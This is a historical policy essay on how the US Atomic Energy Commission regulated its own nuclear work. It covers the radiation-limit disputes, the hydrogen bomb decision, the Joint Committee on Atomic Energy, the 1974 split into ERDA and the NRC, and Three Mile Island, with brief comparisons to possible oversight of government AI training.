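The Commission also paid for much of the research on whether its radiation limits were safe. In 1963 it started a program on the health effects of fallout at Livermore, a weapons laboratory that the University of California ran with Commission money. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, led the program. He had been a student of Glenn Seaborg, who was by then the Commission's chairman.

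In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed 375,000 infants. Gofman's colleague Arthur Tamplin answered that the effect was at least a hundred times smaller, but said fallout might still have caused up to 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. The Commission's head of biology and medicine liked the rebuttal but urged Tamplin to publish his own estimates separately, in a technical journal, which Tamplin refused to do.

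That autumn Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rads a year, a rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. They calculated that if every American received that much, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer each year. They conceded that nobody was getting anywhere near this dose from nuclear power, but wanted the limit cut at least tenfold. In November they told a Senate subcommittee that one of the main foundations of the guidelines was wrong. *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans* (Gofman and Tamplin, 1969) sets out their argument.

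The Commission's scientists had reasonable objections. Gofman and Tamplin had estimated the effects of small doses from the effects of large ones, but the same amount of radiation may do less harm when people receive it slowly. The limits applied at the boundary of a power plant, so the whole country could not have received the maximum dose. Many outside experts agreed with the Commission. The dispute grew bitter, and Gofman accused the agency's officials of having "not a shred of honesty".

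Seaborg argued that the Commission should answer Gofman and Tamplin in public and not punish them. But a Livermore manager had already pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper, and by July 1970 the laboratory had transferred 11 of the 12 people on Tamplin's staff. The Commission blamed budget cuts. Walker finds this unconvincing and considers the transfers retaliation, although he also thinks the pair's cancer estimates were implausible and needlessly alarmed the public. The Los Angeles Times' *John Gofman, 88; physicist warned about radiation risks* is more favorable to Gofman and reports that the two lost nearly all their research funding.

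In June 1971 the Commission proposed design targets for power plants that would in effect cut the public's permitted exposure a hundredfold, far more than the two scientists had first asked for. Its regulatory staff had been pushing for tighter limits before the dispute began, but had met strong opposition inside the agency and from the Joint Committee. Walker thinks the public criticism helped the staff's case, as did the new Environmental Protection Agency, which had taken over some of the Commission's authority on radiation and was preparing to announce stricter limits first.

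### Separating self-regulation from the Cold War

Nobody can say how much of this harm came from self-regulation and how much from the Cold War. The Commission regulated its own weapons work throughout its existence, which fell entirely within the Cold War. No American weapons program of the period had an independent safety regulator for comparison. Such a regulator might also have given in to Cold War pressure, as state mining officials did.

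An independent regulator would probably have found it easier to impose precautions that did not slow weapons development. Moving the tests out of Nevada would have slowed it, and Presidents who approved every series might have overruled a regulator who demanded the move. Testing the milk would not have delayed any weapons. The Commission avoided it because the results might have worried people, which an independent body would have had less reason to care about.

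Uranium mining is a harder case. The judge who dismissed the miners' suit accepted that the government urgently needed a steady supply of uranium, and that warnings might have made miners quit. But the presidential committee found no record of officials giving national security as their reason for leaving the mines unventilated. By 1957 the Commission had so much ore that it was limiting its purchases, so a shortage cannot explain the years of inaction that followed.

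Medical customs partly explain the Commission's record on experiments. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors commonly used patients in research without their knowledge, and other federal agencies also failed to enforce consent rules. But the Commission itself decided to hide the plutonium reports to avoid lawsuits.

### A government that trains its own AI

The direct counterpart in AI would be a government that trains advanced models and approves its own training. No current US program fits that description, because no federal agency has the power to approve AI training. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, probably comes closest to the training part. It uses the department's supercomputers and federal scientific data to train AI models and build research agents. Several of the laboratories involved once belonged to the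 Commission. The program's purpose is scientific discovery, not building successor models, though researchers could use agents that automate research for both.

Congress could exempt federal AI projects from review by accident. If it required permits for training successor models and copied the exemption in the 1954 Act, a company would need permission to train a model for its own customers but not to train the same model under contract for a federal agency. Military and intelligence projects, which outsiders would find hardest to examine, would then escape review. To prevent this, Congress could require federal projects to get the same permit, from an agency that does not run them.

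## Who could check the Commission

No outside agency licensed the Commission's own work, but in the 1946 Act Congress gave powers over the Commission to the President, the armed forces, the courts, a panel of scientists and a congressional committee. The armed forces and the congressional committee pushed hardest, usually for the Commission to move faster.

### The checks in the 1946 Act

The President chose one of the five commissioners as chairman. Mazuzan and Walker write that Congress preferred a group to a single head because it thought deliberation would produce better policy. Under the Act, commissioners served staggered five-year terms after an initial two-year period. Four of Truman's first five choices were registered Republicans. The chairman, David Lilienthal, was an independent who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency.

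The President could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court had ruled in 1935 that a similar list for the Federal Trade Commission excluded all other reasons, so a disagreement over policy was not grounds for removal. Truman had withdrawn his support for the May-Johnson bill partly because it severely limited his power to remove the people in charge, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service report on congressional oversight.

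The Act gave these powers to others:

| Overseer | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| President | Set yearly production of fissionable material; consent at least once a year to weapons research and production | Did not decide individual licenses |
| General Advisory Committee | Advise on scientific and technical matters, meeting at least four times a year | The Commission could ignore the advice |
| Military Liaison Committee | See and comment on all military work; appeal through the Secretary of War or the Navy to the President | Covered military matters only |
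| Federal courts | Review the Commission's actions under general administrative law | Somebody had to sue |
| Joint Committee | Receive full information, summon witnesses and handle all nuclear bills | Could not overturn a decision by itself |

Only the armed forces could formally appeal to the President, and nobody had a similar route for objections about health or safety. The courts could help only people who knew about a decision and had a legal stake in it, which ruled out most challenges to secret weapons work.

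### The hydrogen bomb

The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb tested most of these checks within five months. A hydrogen bomb, which officials called the Super, would use a fission explosion to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. In 1949 nobody knew whether it would work, but in theory designers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding more heavy hydrogen.

*Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972) is a detailed account from the Commission's official history. The Commission opened all its files to Hewlett and Duncan and insisted on cutting only classified information, but this removed most of the numbers behind the arguments over weapons.

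The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and American aircraft picked up the debris within days. The commissioners worried about their duty to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed". But Truman took responsibility for withholding the news from the committee's chairman, Senator McMahon, until September 22, the day before Truman told the public. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, thought about 300 people already knew.

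Commissioner Lewis Strauss wanted to answer the Soviet test with a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb. In early October he described the idea to Sidney Souers, the secretary of the National Security Council, who found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the hydrogen bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos had been studying it since 1947, and the law required the President to approve the Commission's weapons work every year. Truman had evidently approved that work without looking at it closely.

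Lilienthal asked Robert Oppenheimer to call a special meeting of the General Advisory Committee. Eight of its nine members met in Washington from October 28 to 30 and heard from weapons scientists, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the diplomat George Kennan. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but they unanimously opposed making one. The bomb would probably need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that would take a great deal of reactor capacity to make. The members also thought nobody could confine the bomb's use to military targets.

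Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to renounce it too. Glenn Seaborg, who was in Sweden, had written a letter saying he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against the program. It is unclear whether Oppenheimer discussed the letter with the others.

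The commissioners also disagreed. In their report to Truman on November 9, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control, and to let the President go ahead if that failed. Strauss soon went further and urged Truman to build the bomb "at the highest priority". All five agreed that the decision belonged to the President, so the three-to-two majority did not decide the matter.

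McMahon said the advisers' report made him sick. In a letter to Truman of about 5,000 words, he wrote that he saw "no moral dividing line" between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did as much damage. He warned that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The Joint Chiefs told the Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb and the United States not to. They did not need the formal appeal in the 1946 Act, because Johnson sat with Lilienthal and Secretary of State Dean Acheson on the special committee Truman had asked to study the question.

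The two sides in this debate did not have the same information. Defense officials could see the Commission's technical data but told it almost nothing about how they would use the hydrogen bomb. Paul Fine, a physicist on the Commission's staff, estimated that hydrogen bombs, unless very large, would destroy little more than the fission bombs that could be made with the same materials and plants. Defense officials still said they did not know the weapon's military value. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the advisers' position, and Lilienthal sought permission to show it to Oppenheimer. Truman considered it confidential advice, so the scientists had no chance to answer it.

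On January 31 Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal took their recommendation to the White House. Lilienthal, who had resigned and was about to leave, objected that the government had never examined its reliance on weapons of mass destruction. Truman replied that a quiet review might have been possible earlier, but there was now so much public excitement that he had to go ahead. The meeting lasted about ten minutes. The Joint Committee had planned to finish its own recommendation that afternoon.

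In his public statement, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Truman presented the decision as an order for the Commission "to continue its work". In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952.

Almost all of the debate took place in secret. Officials at the Commission's headquarters considered the advisers' report too sensitive for staff discussions. Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, made the first public disclosure on November 1, when he mentioned the Super on a New York television program while accusing scientists of leaking secrets. The newspapers missed the remark for more than two weeks. When the Washington Post reported it, Truman told McMahon and the Attorney General to stop the leaks. The dispute became front-page news only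 in mid-January, two weeks before the decision. Congress as a whole never voted on whether to begin.

The advisers and the commissioners who agreed with them gained some time. Lilienthal told Acheson that if the Commission had supported the Super in November, nobody would have considered the basic issues. It was also reasonable for an elected President to overrule three commissioners on a question of national defense. The Super's supporters had a serious argument too, since they expected the Soviet Union to build the weapon secretly whatever the United States did, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. But Truman decided without any public examination of the evidence, and after his scientific advisers had lost the chance to reply to their critics.

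Removal protection made little difference, because the commissioners were only advising the President. They could disagree with him without losing their jobs, but he didn't need their agreement. Hewlett and Duncan write that by 1952 the Commission had lost its unusual independence and was becoming an ordinary part of the executive branch. Its duty to inform Congress may have contributed to this. When Acheson planned a broader study of nuclear strategy in January 1950, he left out the Commission's chairman, partly because the Commission would have to tell the Joint Committee about the study.

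Protecting members from dismissal would matter more for an AI agency with the final say over training projects, because a President who disliked one of their decisions might otherwise replace them.

### The Joint Committee as promoter

The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in either group. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. Because the same 18 people prepared nuclear bills for both houses, the House and Senate usually received identical reports. When the two houses passed different versions, committee members negotiated the compromise. The Joint Committee averaged about 20 staff members, while a 1946 law limited most standing committees to ten.

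The Joint Committee could also see secrets that other committees could not. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed about nuclear matters, and let the committee classify information of its own. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

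From 1951 the Joint Committee also had time to block certain decisions before they took effect. For example, before the Commission could share Restricted Data with another country, it had to submit the proposal to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions, including some long-term electricity contracts. The committee rarely needed to block a decision, because the Commission usually negotiated with it first.

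Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal published a study of the committee in 1961 and a book on it in 1963. In passages of the 1961 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service, they describe the committee as fairly passive until late 1949, when it began to urge a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand its programs. In 1955 it turned to speeding up civilian nuclear power. They thought its most important feature was a "positive sense of mission", meaning that its members agreed on what they wanted the nuclear program to achieve.

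The hydrogen bomb debate came at the start of this change. In September 1949 Lilienthal told the committee that speeding up existing plans would be enough. McMahon disagreed. He and the committee's staff director, William Borden, believed the country could never have enough atomic bombs, and Borden's staff listed every measure they could think of to increase its nuclear strength. Borden also spoke regularly by telephone with Commissioner Dean, a former law partner of McMahon's. The committee was supposed to oversee the Commission, but its chairman and staff were helping one group of commissioners win an argument with the other.

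The committee's later methods were more formal. In 1958 its members would not support John McCone as chairman of the Commission until he assured them that he shared their view of how it should operate. He later worked with them even against the President's budget policy. Green and Rosenthal found that the committee ignored budget ceilings that would have ruled out its favorite projects. From 1957 it also used legislation to start projects that the executive branch opposed. They concluded that under ordinary committees, the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. People who wanted more nuclear weapons or power stations could reasonably count the committee's influence as a success.

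### When the committee did restrain the Commission

The Joint Committee did sometimes criticize the Commission. Its longest early investigation followed the loss of a bottle holding 289 grams of uranium at the Commission's Argonne laboratory near Chicago. Employees noticed in February 1949 that it was missing, but the Commission waited until late March to ask the FBI to investigate and did not tell McMahon until April 27. By mid-May technicians had recovered all but about four grams. Newspapers also reported that a Communist student had received a Commission fellowship.

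Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" and demanded his resignation. Truman supported Lilienthal, and the law protected him from dismissal over policy, but he still faced hostile questions in hearings that ran from May 26 to August 25. The majority cleared the Commission in an 87-page report, while Hickenlooper's three-page dissent complained of loose security and slow progress on weapons. Hewlett and Duncan judge that the hearings left Lilienthal exhausted and the Commission "confused and cautious".

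The committee also challenged Strauss after he returned as chairman of the Commission in 1953. He was also advising President Eisenhower, and he withheld some information because he said this advice was confidential. Senator Anderson fought him over it, most publicly during the dispute about the Fermi reactor. In late 1958 Strauss turned down another term.

These confrontations got information out of the Commission and caused trouble for two of its chairmen, but the committee did less to keep the Commission from moving too fast. Hickenlooper wanted more weapons and tighter secrecy, and Anderson's committee pressed for faster reactor development during the same years that it questioned the Fermi permit.

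Legislators responsible for spending across the whole government set some of the firmest limits on the Commission. In 1949 Congress made the Commission's funding conditional on its not starting construction without an accurate estimate of the total cost. The Commission had been starting work when plans were 15 percent complete. Its production chief now expected to wait until they were 80 percent complete, which would delay one plutonium-processing plant by at least five months. The House Appropriations Committee often criticized the Commission's programs, while the Joint Committee generally defended them in the early years.

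The Joint Committee's experience suggests that a specialized overseer can come to share its agency's interests. The committee's members and staff became important because nuclear energy was important, and they got most of their knowledge from the programs they supervised. Other legislators knew too little to question them. Green and Rosenthal found that when the committee was largely united, Congress almost always followed it, even over the administration's strong opposition. They also noted that Congress had fewer alternatives because the committee and the executive branch settled many important questions in private.

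The Cold War explains part of this, because many legislators outside the Joint Committee also wanted more bombs. A less specialized committee might have approved them with less understanding. Expertise also helped the Joint Committee recognize when the Commission was hiding something. If Congress created an AI agency, it could have a specialist committee oversee it and give the same evidence to a second committee with no particular interest in faster AI development.

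### The end of the Joint Committee

The committee's unity weakened in the early 1970s, when some of its members began to worry about the safety of nuclear power. Symington was shocked by how closely the committee worked with the Commission and the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine program. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the Commission's new chairman, reorganized its staff without the committee's approval. Committee members disagreed about how to respond, and her changes remained in place.

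In October 1974 the House told its Interior Committee to review civilian nuclear programs, which ended the Joint Committee's exclusive oversight of them. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of its power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it on August 5. Other committees took over its work.

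In 2004 the commission investigating the September 11 attacks suggested the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service was cautious, and pointed out that both congressional intelligence committees already had the right to be "fully and currently informed". That right had never given them comparable power. Congress also could not copy all of the old committee's powers, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not cancel executive decisions without passing a law.

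## The 1974 breakup and what separation changed

The Joint Committee lasted more than two years longer than the agency it oversaw. In October 1974 Congress voted to replace the Commission with two new agencies for two different reasons. Many people no longer trusted the Commission to regulate reactors, and the White House wanted a single agency to run research on every kind of energy.

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

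The disputes over emergency cooling and radiation limits badly hurt the Commission's reputation, and so did a dispute over the warm water that power plants discharge. Plants use river or lake water to cool their steam and usually return it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which can harm fish. The problem was worse at nuclear plants because they used heat less efficiently than coal plants did. In the late 1960s, members of Congress and other agencies urged the Commission to regulate this waste heat. The Commission answered that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it opposed bills that would have given it the power, unless coal plants had to follow the same rules. According to Walker and Wellock, it feared that nuclear power would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage.

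The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on January 1, 1970, settled the question of authority by requiring every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions and describe them in a detailed statement. The Commission took 11 months to issue its final rules for these reviews. Officials feared that broad environmental reviews would slow an already overloaded licensing process, and they thought nuclear power did less harm than coal.

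Environmentalists took the Commission to court over a plant that was under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. They objected to four of its rules:

- The boards that held licensing hearings could ignore environmental issues unless a party or the staff raised them.
- Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation at a hearing that the Commission had announced before March 4, 1971.
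- A board could not make its own judgment about certain effects if another agency had certified that the project met that agency's standards.
- If a plant already had a construction permit when NEPA took effect, the Commission would not formally consider the environment until the company needed an operating license.

On July 23, 1971, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Commission in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. NEPA required the staff's environmental statement to "accompany" an application through the agency's review. Under the Commission's first rule, a hearing board could receive the statement and never open it. The judges wrote that this "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". They thought it unrealistic to expect an opponent with enough "information, energy and money" to always appear and raise whatever the staff had missed.

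The judges said that the Commission itself had to weigh a plant's benefits against its environmental harm at every important stage, and that delay and expense did not excuse it from doing so. They did not tell it how to strike the balance. According to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, the Commission would have to reconsider permits and licenses from before March 4, 1971. Power companies protested that plants almost ready to run would now have to wait.

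The case was about environmental law, and an overworked agency with no duty to promote nuclear power might also have tried to keep its reviews short. But the Commission defended its long transition period partly as a way to avoid "unreasonable delays" in plants that the country "urgently needed", which sounded like an admission to anyone who already suspected it of putting construction first.

### Schlesinger's change of course

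Glenn Seaborg resigned that July after ten years as chairman, and President Nixon replaced him with James Schlesinger, an official from the White House budget office. Schlesinger and William Doub, another new commissioner, decided not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and their colleagues agreed.

On October 20 Schlesinger told a meeting of industry groups in Bal Harbour, Florida, not to expect the Commission to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles". He said promoting and protecting the industry had been justified while it was getting started, but now that the industry was close to maturity, the Commission should act mainly as "a referee serving the public interest".

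Congress had not changed the 1954 Act, however, so the Commission still had a legal duty to promote nuclear power while its chairman was rejecting that role. Many environmentalists liked the speech, but the number of contested licensing hearings kept growing. The national hearing on emergency cooling put the doubts of the Commission's own experts on front pages. The plan to store highly radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, also embarrassed the Commission. The Commission had announced the plan in 1970 without thoroughly studying the rock and groundwater, and by 1972 the state geologist and other critics had turned out to be right about the site.

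Critics increasingly blamed the dual mandate, which one compared to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". The idea of separate agencies was nearly as old as the 1954 Act. Britain had already adopted it, but in the 1950s it had seemed premature in the United States. Walker and Wellock write that support for separation grew with opposition to nuclear power and with the industry's concerns. Critics hoped a new regulator would be stricter, while companies hoped it would be faster.

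### Nixon's plans for energy research

Nixon's first plan for reorganizing energy would have left the Commission's two jobs together. In January 1971 he proposed turning seven departments into four, including an expanded Interior Department called the Department of Natural Resources. The new department would have set the policy and budget for the Commission's research, but the Commission would have kept its laboratories and its licensing power, according to *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill that broke up the agency. Congress held hearings on the 1971 plan but did not pass it.

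On June 29, 1973, Nixon proposed the much more drastic step of dividing the Commission's work between two new agencies. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would take over its research and production, along with most of the government's other energy research, and a Nuclear Energy Commission would take over licensing. He also announced a five-year, $10 billion energy research program. The senators attributed the change of plan to the growing importance of energy research and a wish to make the best use of the Commission's existing laboratories.

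Arab states began an oil embargo in October. On November 7 Nixon asked Congress on national television to pass this part of the plan ahead of the more controversial natural resources department. He wanted the country to become self-sufficient in energy. Nixon had announced the plan more than three months before the embargo, so the embargo can't have inspired it, but it did hurry the bill along.

The senators described the two main purposes as bringing together scattered energy research and strengthening the regulation of a fast-growing industry. They called separating regulation from promotion an "additional purpose", a response to "growing criticism" of a conflict between the two. The budget office's memo to President Ford, in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), also put energy research first and described the separation as "a reform long sought by many groups".

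*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) is the first detailed history of how the law passed. Thomas Wellock is the NRC's historian and Eric Boyle is the Department of Energy's. In a Department of Energy (2025) article about the book, Boyle says that various factors led to the Commission's abolition.

The energy crisis probably explains the timing of the breakup better than distrust of the Commission does. Nixon's 1971 plan shows that he did not then see the Commission's conflict of interest as a reason to break it up. But creating a single energy research agency did not require an independent nuclear regulator. Congress could have moved the whole Commission, including its licensing staff, into the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), and the loss of trust is the best explanation for why it did not.

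### What Congress divided

The bill met almost no opposition. A Senate subcommittee approved it 5–0 in April 1974, and the full Committee on Government Operations approved it 10–0 in May. On October 9 the House accepted the final version 372–1, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 976*. Ford signed it two days later, and both agencies began work on January 19, 1975.

The Commission's work went to the following places:

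| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| Licensing and inspecting private reactors and nuclear materials | NRC |
| Safety research to support licensing | NRC |
| Developing new reactors | ERDA |
| Researching and producing nuclear weapons | ERDA |
| Running the laboratories and uranium enrichment plants | ERDA |
| Overseeing the safety of weapons plants | ERDA |

The administration's original bill would have changed the regulator much less. It would have renamed the Commission, let the sitting commissioners keep their jobs without a new Senate vote, and left the regulatory staff organized as before. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought this staff had been "weak and undernourished". In 1969 only $9 million of the $239 million budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors went to regulation. Regulation's share had risen from about 4 to 14 percent by 1974, but the regulators'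 one laboratory was worth $1.7 million, compared with $9.7 billion for the Commission's facilities as a whole.

The final law created a five-member NRC with separate offices for reactors, nuclear materials and research. The research office addressed one of the old agency's clearest failures, its reactor developers' refusal to pay for studies the safety staff wanted. Under the administration's bill, the new regulator would have had to depend on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for research. The senators wanted it to have its own research managers and guaranteed access to ERDA's laboratories, which had the necessary equipment.

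The materials office dealt with another old weakness. In the 1950s the commissioners had trusted companies to guard fissionable material because it was valuable. An internal study now found the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate" against theft by terrorists. One reason was that regulators had given it less attention than reactor safety.

ERDA was much bigger than the NRC. The budget office expected ERDA to have about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees in its first year, compared with roughly $140 million and 1,900 employees for the NRC. ERDA got about 90 percent of its budget from the Commission, along with some 85,000 contractor employees who ran the Commission's plants and laboratories. Environmental groups therefore feared that nuclear projects would dominate the new agency. The senators responded by adding a statement that ERDA should not give any energy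 technology "unwarranted priority".

Weapons were the largest item in the budget ERDA inherited, at $1.54 billion. The senators expected ERDA to run this work "in much the same manner" as the Commission had, and asked for a study of whether to move it to the Defense Department. The weapons work stayed with ERDA and later passed to the Department of Energy. Boyle says that in recent years more than two-thirds of the Department of Energy's budget has gone to weapons and their legacy, including cleanup of old sites.

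Congress had ended the dual mandate for private reactors but left ERDA to regulate most of its own facilities. Both the administration and the senators wanted the NRC to license some ERDA projects, including demonstration reactors that supplied electricity and storage sites for commercial high-level waste. The weapons plants and laboratories still needed no outside license. In 1988 Congress set up an independent board on safety at defense nuclear sites, but it can only make recommendations.

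In September 2026 a bipartisan committee of the New Mexico legislature wrote to the Energy Secretary and the President, complaining that the federal government was weakening safety requirements and obstructing independent oversight. The committee called this an "urgent threat" to workers, communities and national security, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026). It addressed the Energy Secretary and the President because no licensing agency had authority over the nuclear work.

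### The same staff and Three Mile Island

The NRC took nearly all of its staff and duties from the AEC's regulatory division. It kept the two-step licensing process, and the same safeguards committee reviewed applications. According to Walker and Wellock, the main difference was that the NRC had the final say on safety, so officials responsible for developing reactors were less able to override it.

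The first serious accident under the NRC came two months after the agency opened. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Engineers had relied on backups to take over if a system failed, and they now had to consider how a single event could disable several systems at once.

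In October 1975 the NRC published a study of severe accidents that the Commission had ordered three years earlier. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work with help from the Commission's staff. He concluded that nuclear power was much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Some critics said that his data did not support the study's confident summary, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. The NRC took more than three years to do this, but an agency that also promoted nuclear power might have found it harder.

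On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control panel did not make the problem clear. The emergency cooling system started correctly, but the operators cut its flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted.

Around 144,000 people left the area over five days after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie added to the alarm by worrying that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, before his staff worked out that there was too little oxygen for an explosion. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

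Separating regulation from the promotion of nuclear power did not give regulators a better idea of what could go wrong, and they had prepared for a different accident. The old Commission had concentrated on a break in a large pipe, and the NRC had continued to treat this as the most likely way for a reactor to lose its coolant. Neither agency had paid enough attention to small failures that operators could make worse. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the industry.

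A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It concluded that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that the agency was so busy licensing plants that it neglected wider safety questions. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. If the Kemeny commission was right about the NRC's attitude, four years of legal separation had not been enough to change the habits of the staff it inherited from the AEC.

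The accident changed more of these habits than the 1974 Act had. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980. It tightened operator training and testing, placed at least two inspectors at every plant site, and created an office to study problems at working reactors. It also required companies to plan how to evacuate everyone within ten miles. A regulator that also promoted nuclear power might have resisted some of these steps, but nobody can test this, because any agency would have faced enormous pressure after a meltdown.

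### Did the NRC stop construction?

People who want more nuclear power often make the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no duty to promote it has little reason to approve anything. Willard Libby was already worried about excessive regulation in 1955, when the same agency both regulated and promoted nuclear power.

The figures for individual plants seem to support this complaint. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a 175-megawatt plant in Massachusetts, applied for a construction permit in 1956 and received an operating license in 1960. The plant cost about $39 million. The owners of Seabrook, a 1,150-megawatt plant in New Hampshire, applied in 1973 and did not get an operating license until 1990. Seabrook cost more than $6 billion, which is over 20 times as much per megawatt as Yankee Rowe before adjusting for inflation.

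In a 1994 report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, the consulting firm Towers Perrin called the NRC's practices a "serious threat" to nuclear energy. The consultants complained that the NRC told companies exactly how to meet its goals, even if the companies' own methods worked, and did little to separate important safety problems from trivial ones. The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, partly agreed, saying the agency might be causing "more costs than justified by health and safety".

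The NRC then made more use of calculations of how likely different accidents were, so that it could focus on the greatest risks. But in 1997 the commissioners required a water spray system in the containment of a new Westinghouse design, even though the design was "safe enough" without it according to the calculations. The large uncertainties in the calculations gave the commissioners some reason to want the extra protection, but this is the kind of decision the industry had in mind.

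The NRC's licensing record is harder to reconcile with the complaint. The agency resumed full-power licensing in August 1980 and approved more than 40 reactors over the next nine years. Much of the later delay at Seabrook came from the governor of Massachusetts, who refused to help plan an evacuation because he thought the nearby beaches could not be cleared. In response, the NRC changed its rules in 1988 so that it could judge a plan the company had written itself. It also gave a low-power license to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never went into commercial service because its owner reached a settlement with New York State.

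The timing also counts against the complaint. Companies placed their last reactor orders of the period in 1978, before Three Mile Island and most of the costly rules that followed it. Licensing had been slowing since the 1960s, when the same agency both licensed and promoted nuclear power. It slowed largely because there were more applications and the designs were more complicated.

Companies had also made expensive mistakes. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered to build complete plants at a fixed price, and together lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Their low prices helped convince utilities that nuclear plants were already competitive. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967, many of them far larger than any that had ever run. Large coal plants, which designers had scaled up in the same way, disappointed their owners too.

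Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made long construction projects much more expensive. The 1974 Senate report included industry forecasts that the country would go from 43 reactors to 1,000 by 2000. About 100 were running by the late 1980s. Even a very lenient regulator could not have made power companies build the rest if they did not need the electricity.

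Public opposition was another cause, and it also limited what the NRC could do. In 1990 the agency proposed to stop regulating materials with very low levels of radioactivity so it could spend more time on serious hazards. Protesters at public meetings demanded that the commissioners resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC postponed the plan.

NRC rules added to the cost of nuclear power, as Selin acknowledged, but these examples cannot show by how much. Walker and Wellock attribute the difference between Yankee Rowe and Seabrook to a combination of technology, administration and politics. The two plants also differed greatly in size, and Seabrook's owners applied to the AEC more than a year before the NRC existed.

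### The push for faster approvals since 2024

Congress accepted part of the industry's complaint in the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. This resembles the 1954 Act's instruction to regulate some reactors as little as safety allowed. But the ADVANCE Act did not direct the NRC to get reactors built, and the NRC has no reactor program of its own.

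President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14300, which ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on a new reactor within 18 months. In 1970 the old Commission took longer than that on average to issue a construction permit alone. The order also directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. If that description is accurate, the President has asked the regulator to take up part of the promotional job that Congress separated from regulation in 1974.

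The following month Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC. The 1974 Act lists the same grounds for dismissal as the 1946 Act, but Hanson said Trump had given no cause. His dismissal may affect the agency more than any single rule, because the remaining commissioners know they could lose their jobs too.

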